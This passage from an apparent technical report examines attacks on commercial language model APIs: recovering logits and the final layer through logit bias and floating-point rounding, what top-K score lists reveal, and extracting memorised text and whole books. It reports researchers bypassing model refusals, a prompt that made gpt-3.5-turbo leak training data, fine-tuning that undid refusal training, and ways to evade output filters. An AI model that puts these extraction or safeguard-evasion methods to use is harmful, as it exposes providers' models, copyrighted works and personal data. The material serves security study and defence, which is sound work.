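They reasoned that hidden dimensions are traditionally powers of two and that faulty responses can only raise the measurement. About 500 corrupted responses would make a model with 4,096 dimensions look like one with 4,600. Most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, so they concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. They added that the total could be much higher if the model is a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some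 of its parameters at a time.

The upper limit is much better supported than the guess. Carlini and colleagues found that OpenAI's babbage-002 has 1,536 dimensions, so OpenAI does not always choose powers of two. The LLaMA dimensions are all multiples of 128, and so is 4,608, which lies within the measured range and would not require any responses to have been corrupted. OpenAI confirmed Carlini and colleagues' figures for two other versions of the model but has not released those figures, so outsiders cannot use them to settle the question.

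### What the interfaces return today

OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 on 28 September 2026 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 on 23 October 2026. Its newest models return less information. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support log-probabilities or custom temperatures, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to stop requesting log-probabilities from any GPT-6 model that reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first.

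The guide's instruction applies only when reasoning is on, and developers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The previous generation had a similar division. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that gpt-5.4 returned 20 log-probabilities with reasoning off. Google Cloud's reference page also still lists log-probabilities as an output.

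The cheapest form of the 2024 attack no longer works on OpenAI's most capable models because they don't return log-probabilities. The slower form needs only text output and a logit bias. OpenAI's API reference still documents logit bias, though reasoning models have generally not accepted it. A provider that wants to know its exposure should test each model and mode separately, because a single setting can change the result.

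### What rounding gives away

The 2024 attacks recovered logits only up to a shared constant. Adding 5 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor which token scores highest under any given bias, so in exact arithmetic no output reveals the constant. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that floating-point rounding can reveal it, even when the service returns only text.

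Computers store such numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so large numbers are spaced further apart than small ones. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits. Below 10, it can tell 9.00 from 9.03, but above 10 it has to round 10.03 to 10.0. Now compare two models with two tokens each:

| | Logits of A and B | After adding 1.00 to A and 2.03 to B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 9.00 and 8.00 | 10.0 and 10.0 | A, if ties go to A |
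| Second model | 8.00 and 7.00 | 9.00 and 9.03 | B |

Both models give A a probability of 73.1%, so their log-probabilities are identical. B would win by 0.03 in both cases if the arithmetic were exact. Because the winners differ, the caller can tell that the first model's scores had reached 10 and the second's had not. The caller can narrow down the original logits in the same way by varying the biases.

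Real systems store numbers in binary, and the spacing between representable numbers doubles at every power of two. For the common 32-bit format, Chen and Gong prove that a caller can recover two logits exactly with at most 52 queries. Once the caller knows one logit exactly, they can calculate all the others from the differences between the logits.

The proof assumes that the service always picks the highest-scoring token, breaks ties in a fixed order, and adds each bias in one correctly rounded step. It also assumes that the logits stay exactly the same when the caller repeats a prompt, that the caller knows roughly how large the logits are, and that the permitted biases are large enough to move them past a power of two.

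Chen and Gong tested the method on 11 public models with between 14 million and 4 billion parameters. When they fixed the expected range in advance, it recovered the logits for 504 of 704 prompts, including every prompt that fell within the range. For the rest, it often returned wrong values. A version that searched many ranges and tried several pairs of tokens recovered 632 and accepted no wrong answers. With larger biases for two of the models, it recovered all 704. They calculated these last two results from saved logits.

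The researchers also tried complete queries on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used programs for running models. On each, the method succeeded for all 128 prompts to a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, using about 118 queries per prompt. The researchers controlled all these systems and did not test a commercial service.

The assumption about repeated prompts may be the hardest to meet in practice. Busy services process many customers' requests in batches, and a change in batch size can alter the order of calculations and therefore the rounding. When Chen and Gong changed the batch size on two models, the logits moved slightly, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs changed. Occasional wrong answers are less of an obstacle. With one in ten answers reversed at random, a caller who asked each question once almost always failed, but one who repeated questions until the answer was statistically clear succeeded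 in 2,502 of 2,520 simulated attempts.

The extra constant makes it possible to recover the average row of W. Log-probabilities reveal W only with that row subtracted, because adding the same numbers to every row changes the logits but not the probabilities. Chen and Gong recovered the missing row for a tiny model with 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64. From text alone, they obtained its complete last layer up to an unknown G, with a relative error of a few parts per million. The smallest successful run took 1.4 million queries. Less than 2% of them measured the constant, and the rest measured the ordinary differences between logits. At the same number of queries per logit, a model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096 would take about 11 billion queries, so the result doesn't make copying a large model's last layer any more practical.

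A service can easily fix the new part of the leak by subtracting the highest logit from every logit before it adds the bias. Models whose logits differ only by a constant then look the same. In Chen and Gong's experiment, this removed all 2,578 cases where such a shift had changed the winner. Many programs already subtract the highest score, but they do so after adding the bias, which removed none of these cases. The fix barely affects customers, since it changed no choices across 9,216 random biases. However, anyone who can set a bias can still learn the differences between logits.

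### Whether one layer is worth protecting

A competitor who has W still lacks all the layers that compute h, so they cannot run the model. In a model like the smallest LLaMA, W makes up about 2% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues wrote that learning the layer appears to have no immediate practical consequences. Finlayson and colleagues went further and argued that providers need not change their interfaces, because knowing the hidden dimension doesn't give a competitor the rest of the model or improve the competitor's own model.

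Carlini and colleagues anticipated this objection. A model's width often correlates with its total number of parameters, which OpenAI and Google had declined to disclose for their main models, and recovering the layer makes the model slightly less of a black box for later attacks. They also stressed that nobody had previously extracted any exact parameters from a deployed language model, so the result showed that this category of attack was practical. They left open whether such attacks are more dangerous than distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

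OpenAI asked for two of the numbers to be withheld, which suggests it saw some commercial value in them. But a model's width gives a competitor only a rough idea of its size and no information about its training methods or data, so its value is probably modest.

The copied layer is more useful as a tool for collecting other outputs. As in the small example, it lets a caller work out a full response from d scores. Finlayson and colleagues calculated that this reduces the number of queries per response from 25,000 to about 800. The copy can be shared, so only one person has to extract it. Full responses are useful for distillation and for reconstructing hidden prompts. They also contain much of the deeper layers' information about the input. In the image experiments described earlier, Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the 66 to 82 highest scores from the last layer revealed about as much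 as the top two scores from every layer.

Customers and auditors can use the last layer to check on a provider, which is Finlayson and colleagues' main reason for keeping the scores available. All of a model's responses are mixtures of the same d patterns, so the patterns identify the model. If new responses no longer fit these patterns, the provider has changed the last layer. If the scores for a fixed prompt change but still fit, the provider has changed an earlier layer or the system prompt. An auditor could also catch a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of the model's licence, though slight retraining would hide the match.

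The same three researchers described a second signature in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025). Rescaling puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, and the last layer stretches that sphere into an ellipse with many dimensions. Every full set of log-probabilities from the model lies on this ellipse. In tests with four open models, the ellipse identified the right source even after the researchers had copied one model's linear patterns onto another's outputs. Outsiders can't run such checks if the provider withholds all scores.

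Recovering the last layer would matter more if it helped someone extract the layer before it. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do this. Their method relies on multiplication by W preserving mixtures, but earlier layers contain non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, that do not preserve them. Researchers had previously extracted whole networks, but those were far smaller, took continuous numbers as input, and used one simple type of non-linear step. Carlini and colleagues suggested a possible way to find G, based on the fact that providers often store weights with only 4 or 8 bits each. Of all the matrices that fit the responses, only the real one would consist entirely of such values. Searching for it is extremely hard in general, though some cases may be easier.

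Later theoretical work looks beyond the last layer, but in simpler settings. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies how to recover whole models from a family that includes hidden Markov models, an early and much simpler kind of language model. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how queries can recover the weights of attention, the component that lets a model relate words to one another. Its impact statement describes the setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications. Chen and Gong's October 2026 extraction also stopped at the last layer, and none of these works has recovered a second layer from a commercial model.

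## Deciding which token scores to return

The simplest protection against the attacks on the last layer is to withhold every log-probability, but customers and auditors then lose a useful measurement. A provider has several options between returning everything and returning nothing, and some protect much better than others when a caller combines requests.

### Seven settings, from no scores to separate requests

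If a service returns no scores, callers have to estimate probabilities by repeating a request and counting the answers. Estimating a probability near 90% with a typical error of 3 percentage points takes about 100 requests, while one request is enough if the service returns log-probabilities. Honest customers have to make these extra requests whenever they want to know how reliable an answer is. Someone copying the last layer needs far more requests, because they must find scores for thousands of tokens, and a token with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million requests.

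Returning only the chosen token's score lets a developer flag passages where the model gave its own words a low probability. But the developer can't see the alternatives, and so can't tell whether the model nearly wrote the opposite answer or merely a synonym. A caller can also collect other tokens' scores by repeating a request, since each time sampling picks a different token, the caller learns another score. A high temperature makes unusual tokens appear more often, and a logit bias lets the caller choose which token to learn about next.

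A top-K list shows the alternatives and stays the same when the caller repeats the request. Without a logit bias, the caller has no direct way to see the other tokens' scores. This mainly affects evaluators. If they want to compare four possible answers and one is not on the list, they know only that its score was lower than the lowest score shown.

Rounding log-probabilities to the nearest 0.1 keeps each probability within about 5% of its true value, which is accurate enough for a rough confidence figure. It works less well for adding up scores over a long text, because every token with a probability above about 95% rounds to a log-probability of zero and counts as certain. Rounding also doesn't hide the exact score from a caller who can adjust biases in small steps. If the service adds the bias before it rounds, the caller can raise a token's logit until the rounded score changes, and the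 bias needed to change it reveals the missing digits. By halving the range of possible biases with each request, the caller can reduce the uncertainty in the score from 0.1 to 0.0001 in about ten requests.

If the service adds fresh random noise to each response, a caller can cut the error to a tenth by repeating a request 100 times and averaging the scores. The provider can prevent this by computing the noise from the request and a secret key, so that identical requests get identical noise, but then honest evaluators can't average the error away either. A caller can also use the low-rank structure described in the previous section to separate the scores from the noise. The true scores in thousands of responses share the same d patterns and the noise does not, so the caller can still pick out the strong patterns and loses only the weak ones.

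Removing logit bias doesn't affect customers who only read scores, and it blocks the known way to recover hidden scores. Customers who used it to restrict answers to a few options can often use structured output instead. OpenAI's documentation says that the developer supplies a schema that the answer must match. Customers who used small biases to make a word slightly rarer have no good replacement.

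The mildest restriction is to accept a bias or return scores, but never both in the same request. Developers keep both features, but the slower attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which needs only text and a bias, still works. A provider could instead allow both features together and calculate the returned top-K list from the logits before the bias is applied. The bias would then change the text without adding hidden tokens to the list. The provider would also have to withhold the chosen token's score whenever that token is not on the list, or callers could force tokens one by one and read their scores.

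### How much a top-K list hides

*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a caller still doesn't know after seeing one top-K list. It measures how far apart two next-token distributions can be if both could have produced the list. The measure is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same group of tokens. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common.

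Suppose first that the service returns relative scores, meaning logits with an unknown constant added. The largest possible distance is then

U_K = (V − K)exp(τ) / (Z_A + (V − K)exp(τ))

V is the vocabulary size, K is the number of scores shown, and τ is the lowest logit shown. A is the set of tokens shown, and Z_A is the sum of exp(logit) over those tokens. All the caller knows about the V − K hidden tokens is that none of their logits exceeds τ, so their combined weight lies between zero and (V − K)exp(τ). The formula for U_K gives the share of the total probability they would hold if their weight equaled that upper limit.

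For example, if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the five visible logits are 10, 8, 7, 6 and 5, Z_A is about 26,656. Each hidden token's logit is at most 5, so its weight is at most exp(5), or about 148.4, and the 99,995 hidden tokens could have a total weight of up to 14.84 million. This gives U_K ≈ 0.998, almost the maximum. The top token's probability could be anything from 0.15% to 83%.

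Now suppose the service returns normalised log-probabilities, as OpenAI's does, and the five tokens hold 97% of the probability. The caller knows that the hidden tokens share the remaining 3% but not how they share it, so the largest possible distance falls from 0.998 to 0.03.

In this example, whether the scores are normalised matters far more than how many of them the service shows. Nie and colleagues found the same on a real model, a version of Qwen3-0.6B they had trained on maths problems. With unnormalised scores, the uncertainty U_K averaged 0.908 at K = 20 and 0.809 at K = 100 over 3,200 prompts. With normalised scores, it averaged 0.176 at K = 20.

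A caller who receives only relative scores can still estimate the actual probabilities from the text. If they send the same prompt 1,000 times and the five visible tokens come up 970 times in total, they can tell that the five hold about 97% of the probability, with a typical error of half a percentage point. Relative scores therefore delay an attacker by some cheap requests, and they deprive honest customers of the actual probabilities.

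U_K is also a worst case because it allows every hidden token to be as likely as the last visible one. An attacker who knows which public model the provider started from can make a better guess. If further training raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, the uncertainty at K = 20 falls from 0.908 to 0.492. But this assumption was unrealistic for the maths model, where even a limit of 5 failed at 21% of positions.

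The researchers also trained copies on the scores. On maths problems, a copy trained on top-K lists gained 12% of the accuracy that the original had gained from its private training, compared with 56% for a copy trained on full logits. On programming tasks, the figures were 46% and 44%. In both subjects, copies trained on generated text gained more than copies trained on scores. So a top-K limit can slow some kinds of copying, but a provider that sells text can't rely on it to protect the model's abilities.

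### Whether full scores reveal the whole model

U_K describes one list at one position. Lists from different positions are related, and a caller might learn more by combining them. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) examines this relation using a table with one row per prompt and one column for each pairing of a possible continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the prompt and continuation. For a wide range of modern models, a table of much lower rank came close to the real one, which means that the lists are related in a fairly simple way.

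One prompt's row is therefore roughly a mixture of other prompts' rows. Suppose prompt C's row is twice A's minus B's. Someone who knows these weights can generate an answer to C without sending C to the model. They send A and B, compute twice A's logits minus B's, draw a token from the result, append it to both prompts, and repeat. Golowich and colleagues generated answers this way from unrelated and even nonsensical prompts.

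A second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), proves that a caller can use this structure to learn a model's behaviour efficiently. The proof assumes that the caller can send any sequence and receive the log-probability of every possible next token. The number of queries and the computing time grow only as a fixed power of the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The caller ends up with a separate model that produces similar text. This model doesn't contain the original's parameters, but it captures much more of the original than its last layer.

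The proof assumes that the approximation error falls quickly as the rank d increases, to at most 1/d^C for some large constant C. In a real model, OLMo2-1b, the researchers found that the error fell only as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times as large. They also ran a simplified version of their method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The copy, with a rank of 4,000, produced readable text, including a sentence about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". The theorem is therefore a reason to be careful with full scores, but nobody has shown that the method can copy a large model in practice.

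Golowich and colleagues gave the caller scores because learning from random samples of text can be much harder. Even a rank-2 model can contain a pattern that researchers widely believe no efficient method could learn from such samples. An API customer can choose prompts and repeat them, so this doesn't prove that hiding scores protects a model. But their method needs the complete list of scores at each position, which a top-K interface without logit bias doesn't provide.

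### What honest callers do with scores

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right. If it gives 1,000 answers a probability of 80% each, about 800 should be correct. A developer who finds that only 600 are correct can treat 80% as 60% from then on, and send doubtful answers to a person. When Google introduced log-probabilities on its cloud platform, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. Most of these uses need only a few normalised scores per token.

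Customers also want to know whether they are getting the model they pay for. A company that runs someone else's model can save money by *quantizing* it, which means storing the weights with fewer bits, or by substituting a cheaper model. According to OpenAI's API reference, developers can monitor changes to its systems using a field called system_fingerprint, but OpenAI fills in that field itself.

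*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) showed that customers can detect many such changes from text alone. The customer collects several completions of the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then compares them position by position. Suppose the trusted copy returns "the red car" and "the red bus", and the service returns "a blue car" and "a blue bus". The copy's two completions match each other in two positions, and so do the service's. Completions from different sources match in 0.5 positions on average. The test statistic is the sum of the averages for each source minus twice the average across sources, or 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. It would be close to 0 on average if both ran the same model. The customer then shuffles the completions between the two groups many times and recalculates the statistic to check whether chance could explain the result.

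With 25 prompts and an average of 10 completions each, the test detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in word choice) with a median success rate of 77.4% at a 5% false alarm rate. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, though the team states that no provider learned of the results before publication.

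*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an audit of three unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. The same test distinguished one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" from OpenAI's on two sets of exam questions. The researchers caution that passing the test does not certify a service, because the result covers only the samples tested.

These audits don't need token scores, which weakens one argument for returning them. But they do need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Outsiders don't have one for a closed model, so they can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones.

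Scores can provide stronger evidence, but only if the interface returns many of them. Using the ellipse signature from the previous section, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta could even tell the final version of Olmo 2 from its second-to-last training checkpoint. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, they suggest that providers could give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user complained about a harmful response and the provider denied generating it, the third party could check the scores.

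Every known method of faking such scores starts with finding the ellipse. The researchers estimated that the necessary queries would cost about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Extrapolating from small models, they estimated that calculating the larger model's ellipse would take thousands of years. It would be cheaper to splice together genuine scores saved from other responses. To detect this, the third party would need a record of everything the provider had sent, or a way to reconstruct the preceding text from the scores.

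The check in this proposal needs scores for at least as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions, so a user who received only text, or 20 scores per token, could not provide enough data for it. Noise and rounding would also move the scores off the ellipse. The signature is therefore a good reason to give full scores to an auditor, but not to every customer.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) describes a signature that uses only the order of the tokens. The four-token model in the previous section shows why the order can identify a model. Token A's logit always lies halfway between C's and D's, so that model can never rank A above both. The paper proves that forging such a signature is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a problem with no known efficient method. Any change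 to the weights changes the signature completely, so it is good for detecting small changes but can't be used to trace a retrained copy. A complete ranking isn't a harmless substitute for scores, because a ranking of 100,000 tokens can carry about 1.5 million bits, almost as much as the logits.

Returning about five normalised log-probabilities per token, with no logit bias allowed in the same request, seems a reasonable default for ordinary customers. These scores support calibration and most debugging, and they are less useful for copying the model than the text customers already receive.

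### What the major interfaces return

The largest providers have become stricter than that. OpenAI's newest reasoning models return no log-probabilities, as the previous section described, though some of its other models still do. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed receiving 20 log-probabilities per token from GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 23 October 2026.

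Google has moved in the same direction. LangChain, whose software library connects applications to AI models, documents a Gemini setting for 1 to 20 candidate tokens. In J_Kvt's Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned scores but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply confirmed that the omission was intentional for all 3.X models but gave no reason.

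One possible reason is that the answer's scores might help a caller reconstruct parts of the hidden trace. A reasoning model writes that trace before the answer, so the scores depend on it. The scores may also be less useful to customers, because once the trace has settled on an answer, the model is likely to give that answer a probability close to 1 even when it is wrong.

Google has also capped daily requests for log-probabilities. A user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reported an error after three calls saying they had reached the daily maximum. A daily cap slows collection without removing the feature, but one this low is nearly a ban. Frequent changes in access also disrupt developers' work. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a developer who had relied on the scores for almost a year complained that access kept appearing and disappearing.

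### Testing whether a limit holds

Documentation is a poor guide to what a service returns, because the result can depend on the combination of settings. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested two settings in OpenAI's interface, one that includes log-probabilities in the response and another that sets the number of alternative tokens. The first alone returned the chosen token's score. The second alone returned no scores and no error. With both, gpt-5.1 returned five alternatives, while gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.4 returned a server error whenever developers requested two or more. A later post reported that gpt-5.4 now worked but gpt-5.4-mini still failed.

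A tester who saw only the crash might have recorded that gpt-5.4 did not disclose alternatives. But an engineer who fixes the crash may expose them without knowing that anyone relied on it, so the test should accept only a deliberate refusal, such as an error stating that the caller may not request log-probabilities from this model.

A tester can check a top-K limit by fixing one prompt and counting the different tokens whose scores a caller can learn through any series of permitted requests. If the limit is five, the count should stay at five. The tester starts with a plain request, then changes the temperature, the bias, the number of alternatives, streaming and every other setting to see whether the scores of more tokens are revealed. If the count exceeds the model's hidden dimension, a caller can measure that dimension by repeating the process with other prompts.

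Trying every combination of settings is usually impractical, since ten settings with three values each have 59,049 combinations. But they have only 405 pairs of values, and each request tests 45 pairs at once, so a few dozen well-chosen requests can cover every pair. Some random combinations should follow, since a leak might appear only when three settings have particular values.

Schemas and grammars restrict the answer by excluding tokens, which has the same effect on the remaining tokens as giving the excluded ones a very large negative bias. If the service calculates the top-K list after applying the restriction, tokens that would otherwise be hidden take the excluded tokens' places. Calculating the list from the original logits prevents this.

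The full set of tests has to run on every model and endpoint. In the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer noticed that a newer Google interface lacked the score settings offered by an older one. That difference only inconvenienced the developer, but a provider trying to restrict scores can just as easily remove them from its new interface and leave them available through the old one.

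## Keeping training text and hidden instructions out of answers

Even if a provider returns no token scores, the model's text can reveal material memorised during training, such as a person's phone number or a chapter of a novel. It can also reveal the system prompt, which contains the operator's hidden instructions.

### How researchers recognise memorised text

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text, which leaves it able to reproduce some passages word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of memorisation. A passage is *discoverably memorised* if the model completes it correctly when given its real beginning, and *extractably memorised* if someone without the training data can find a prompt that produces it. Providers can test for discoverable memorisation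 with their own data, while outsiders can exploit extractable memorisation.

The two tests find different passages. The researchers had a sample containing 5,010 passages that GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, had discoverably memorised. They generated several hundred billion tokens from random snippets of Wikipedia. The output contained 1,799 of those passages and another 618 that the completion test had missed.

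They counted an output as a copy only if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data. To choose this length, they compared the training data with news articles written after its collection. Apart from quotations, the longest overlap was 25 tokens, so they set the minimum at twice that. For models with secret training data, they searched nine terabytes of public web text instead, which misses any copy whose source is not in that collection. When they checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine, they found 150 copies, while the automatic search had found 70.

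### What $200 extracted from ChatGPT

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, at first looked safer than any other model in the study. With random prompts, 0.02% of its tokens belonged to a copied passage, compared with 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model with less chat training. The researchers then found an unusual kind of prompt that made gpt-3.5-turbo stop responding in its usual chat style. With $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Memorised personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs they tested for it. They reported the flaw to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

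They also gave gpt-3.5-turbo the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages it had just disclosed. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly in only 3.5% of cases, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did so in 75%. Chat training had therefore hidden the text without removing it. An auditor who ran only the completion test on the chat model would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

### Whole books from models sold in 2025

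In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

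These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank their safety. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised. But a small share can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4%, for example, came to about 3,200 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

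GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers noticed that it sometimes accepted an identical request after a delay, so a caller who keeps trying may get further. In December 2025, three months after they notified the companies, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

Such results matter in court. As of January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues, judges in two American cases had found that training on books can be fair use, and both noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the outputs. A German court had ruled that both extracted text and its encoding in the model's weights can be infringing copies, a ruling then under appeal.

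### Counting the attempts an extraction needs

The result of a yes-or-no test for leaks depends on how many times the tester tries. If each attempt extracts a passage with probability p, the probability that at least one of n independent attempts extracts it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, a tester who tries once will usually see no leak, but a caller who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting the passage.

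In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) measure extraction risk by the number of queries required. A service is *(l, b)-inextractable* if a caller needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected passage of l tokens. At b = 0, one query is enough for the most exposed passage, and each additional unit of b doubles the minimum average.

Their threat model is a caller who sees only the API's outputs, including scores for some number of top tokens, and controls the prompt and some sampling settings. To estimate the worst case, they suppose that the caller already knows the protected text and uses everything before the passage as the prompt. The defender then looks up the rank r of each correct next token in the model's list of likely tokens. If the correct token ranks fourth, three others are at least as likely, so its probability cannot exceed 1/4 at any temperature.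 Multiplying these limits gives a ceiling for the whole passage:

p ≤ 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/r_l

For a five-token passage with ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4, the ceiling is 1/8, so the caller needs at least 8 attempts on average and b is 3. Real callers would need more, since they don't know the ranks and can't choose the best settings for each token. The calculation takes little compute because the model can process the whole text in one pass without generating anything.

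A caller who will accept any protected passage has an easier task. With M protected passages, b can fall by up to log₂ M. For about a million passages, log₂ M is about 20, so b could fall from 32 to 12, reducing the number of attempts from about 4.3 billion to about 4,096.

### Why a privacy guarantee does not settle the risk

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one training record changes the model's behaviour very little. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training. A parameter ε limits this change, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A model that barely depends on any one record would seem unable to recite it.

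But suppose the training data contains 10,000 copies of the same software licence. Removing one copy barely changes the model, so the model can satisfy the guarantee for each record and still reproduce the licence word for word.

The formula that Liu and colleagues use shows where the guarantee helps. Let p₀ be the probability of producing a text without having trained on it, and p₁ the probability after training. Differential privacy limits p₁ to

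p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. Take ε = 1 and ignore δ. For a random nine-digit number, p₀ is one in a billion and the limit on p₁ is about 2.7 in a billion, which is excellent protection. For a famous passage with p₀ = 0.5, the limit is 73%, which is hardly a limit at all. Differential privacy restricts how much more likely a text becomes, whereas a copyright holder cares how likely it is.

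Liu and colleagues present this as a proof that protection against telling datasets apart doesn't imply protection against extraction. Their argument compares upper limits, so it shows that the guarantee permits extraction, but not how often extraction happens. They also show that the reverse doesn't hold, because a model that never recites a text can still reveal whether the text was in its training data. A provider concerned about both risks therefore has to test for both.

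Providers often use a practical version of the same idea, *membership inference*, which tests whether an outsider can tell if a text was in the training data. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, tests based on the model's raw confidence tracked extraction risk fairly well. Tests that corrected for a text's inherent predictability tracked that risk less well, even though one of them was best at detecting training data.

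### Which remedies reduce memorised output

Removing duplicates from the training data made almost no difference to how much text could be extracted from Pythia 6.9B, an open model, even though models memorise repeated text more readily. Nasr and colleagues estimated that the ordinary version had 6,762,021 extractable 50-token sequences and the deduplicated version had 6,761,831. They attribute the similarity to the coarse method of deduplication, which left many repeated passages in place. Liu and colleagues warn that careless deduplication could even make text easier to extract, because unusual passages were among the easiest to extract and removing near-copies makes the remaining text more unusual. They inferred this from the passages they studied and did not train a deduplicated model to check it.

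Differentially private training reduced extraction somewhat when Liu and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 on a company's emails, but choosing a stricter ε did not reduce extraction by orders of magnitude, especially for passages of 10 tokens. The method is best suited to protecting personal details that appear in only one or two records.

Further training after the main run had a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on passages from books, allowing about 4.3 billion attempts per passage (b = 32). They found that 20% of the passages could be extracted from the original model. Instruction training and additional training against verbatim copying reduced this to 0.4%, and adding limits on the API reduced it to 0.03%. They did not test a commercial service.

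The 0.4% figure may be too optimistic because it rests on the assumption that a passage's real beginning is the best prompt for extracting it. That was true in Liu and colleagues' own comparison, which used a GPT-2 model without chat training. With gpt-3.5-turbo, real beginnings extracted the text in only 3.5% of cases, even though the model had already disclosed that text in response to a different prompt.

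Fine-tuning can also undo refusal training. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 all refuse to recite long excerpts when asked directly, but *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning them brings back verbatim recall of copyrighted books. The researchers fine-tuned the OpenAI and Google models through the companies' own APIs, so a provider that sells fine-tuning has to repeat its extraction tests on fine-tuned models.

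An output filter instead compares each answer with a collection of protected text and blocks matches, regardless of which prompt produced them. Its effectiveness depends on how it defines a match. Suppose it blocks any run of 50 identical words. If the model reproduces a book but changes one word in every 41, the longest identical run is 40 words, and the filter passes the entire book even though almost 98% of the words are the same. Models make such small changes without being asked to, for example by writing "kick" instead of "bang" or leaving out a comma.

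Ahmed and colleagues' method for measuring copying would also make a better filter. It finds identical runs, joins neighbouring runs separated by at most two words, and discards joined runs shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. In the example, three runs of 40 words with one changed word between them become a single match of 120 words. The researchers chose strict thresholds to avoid false accusations, so a provider might choose lower ones.

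A filter should also examine the conversation as a whole, because a caller can request a book in short pieces. A filter that compares words in one language will miss translations. Filters can also need a lot of storage at scale. The index that Nasr and colleagues built to search their nine terabytes of text took up 45 terabytes. A filter can itself leak information. In the book experiments, Google's API sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to its policy on reciting copyrighted material, from which a caller can infer that the model was probably reciting something. A refusal that gave no specific reason would reveal less.

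Text that must never appear is safest left out of the training data. For everything else, the best available option is probably to train the model against copying and add a near-match filter, which can catch some of the copied text that unusual prompts bring back.

### How callers obtain system prompts

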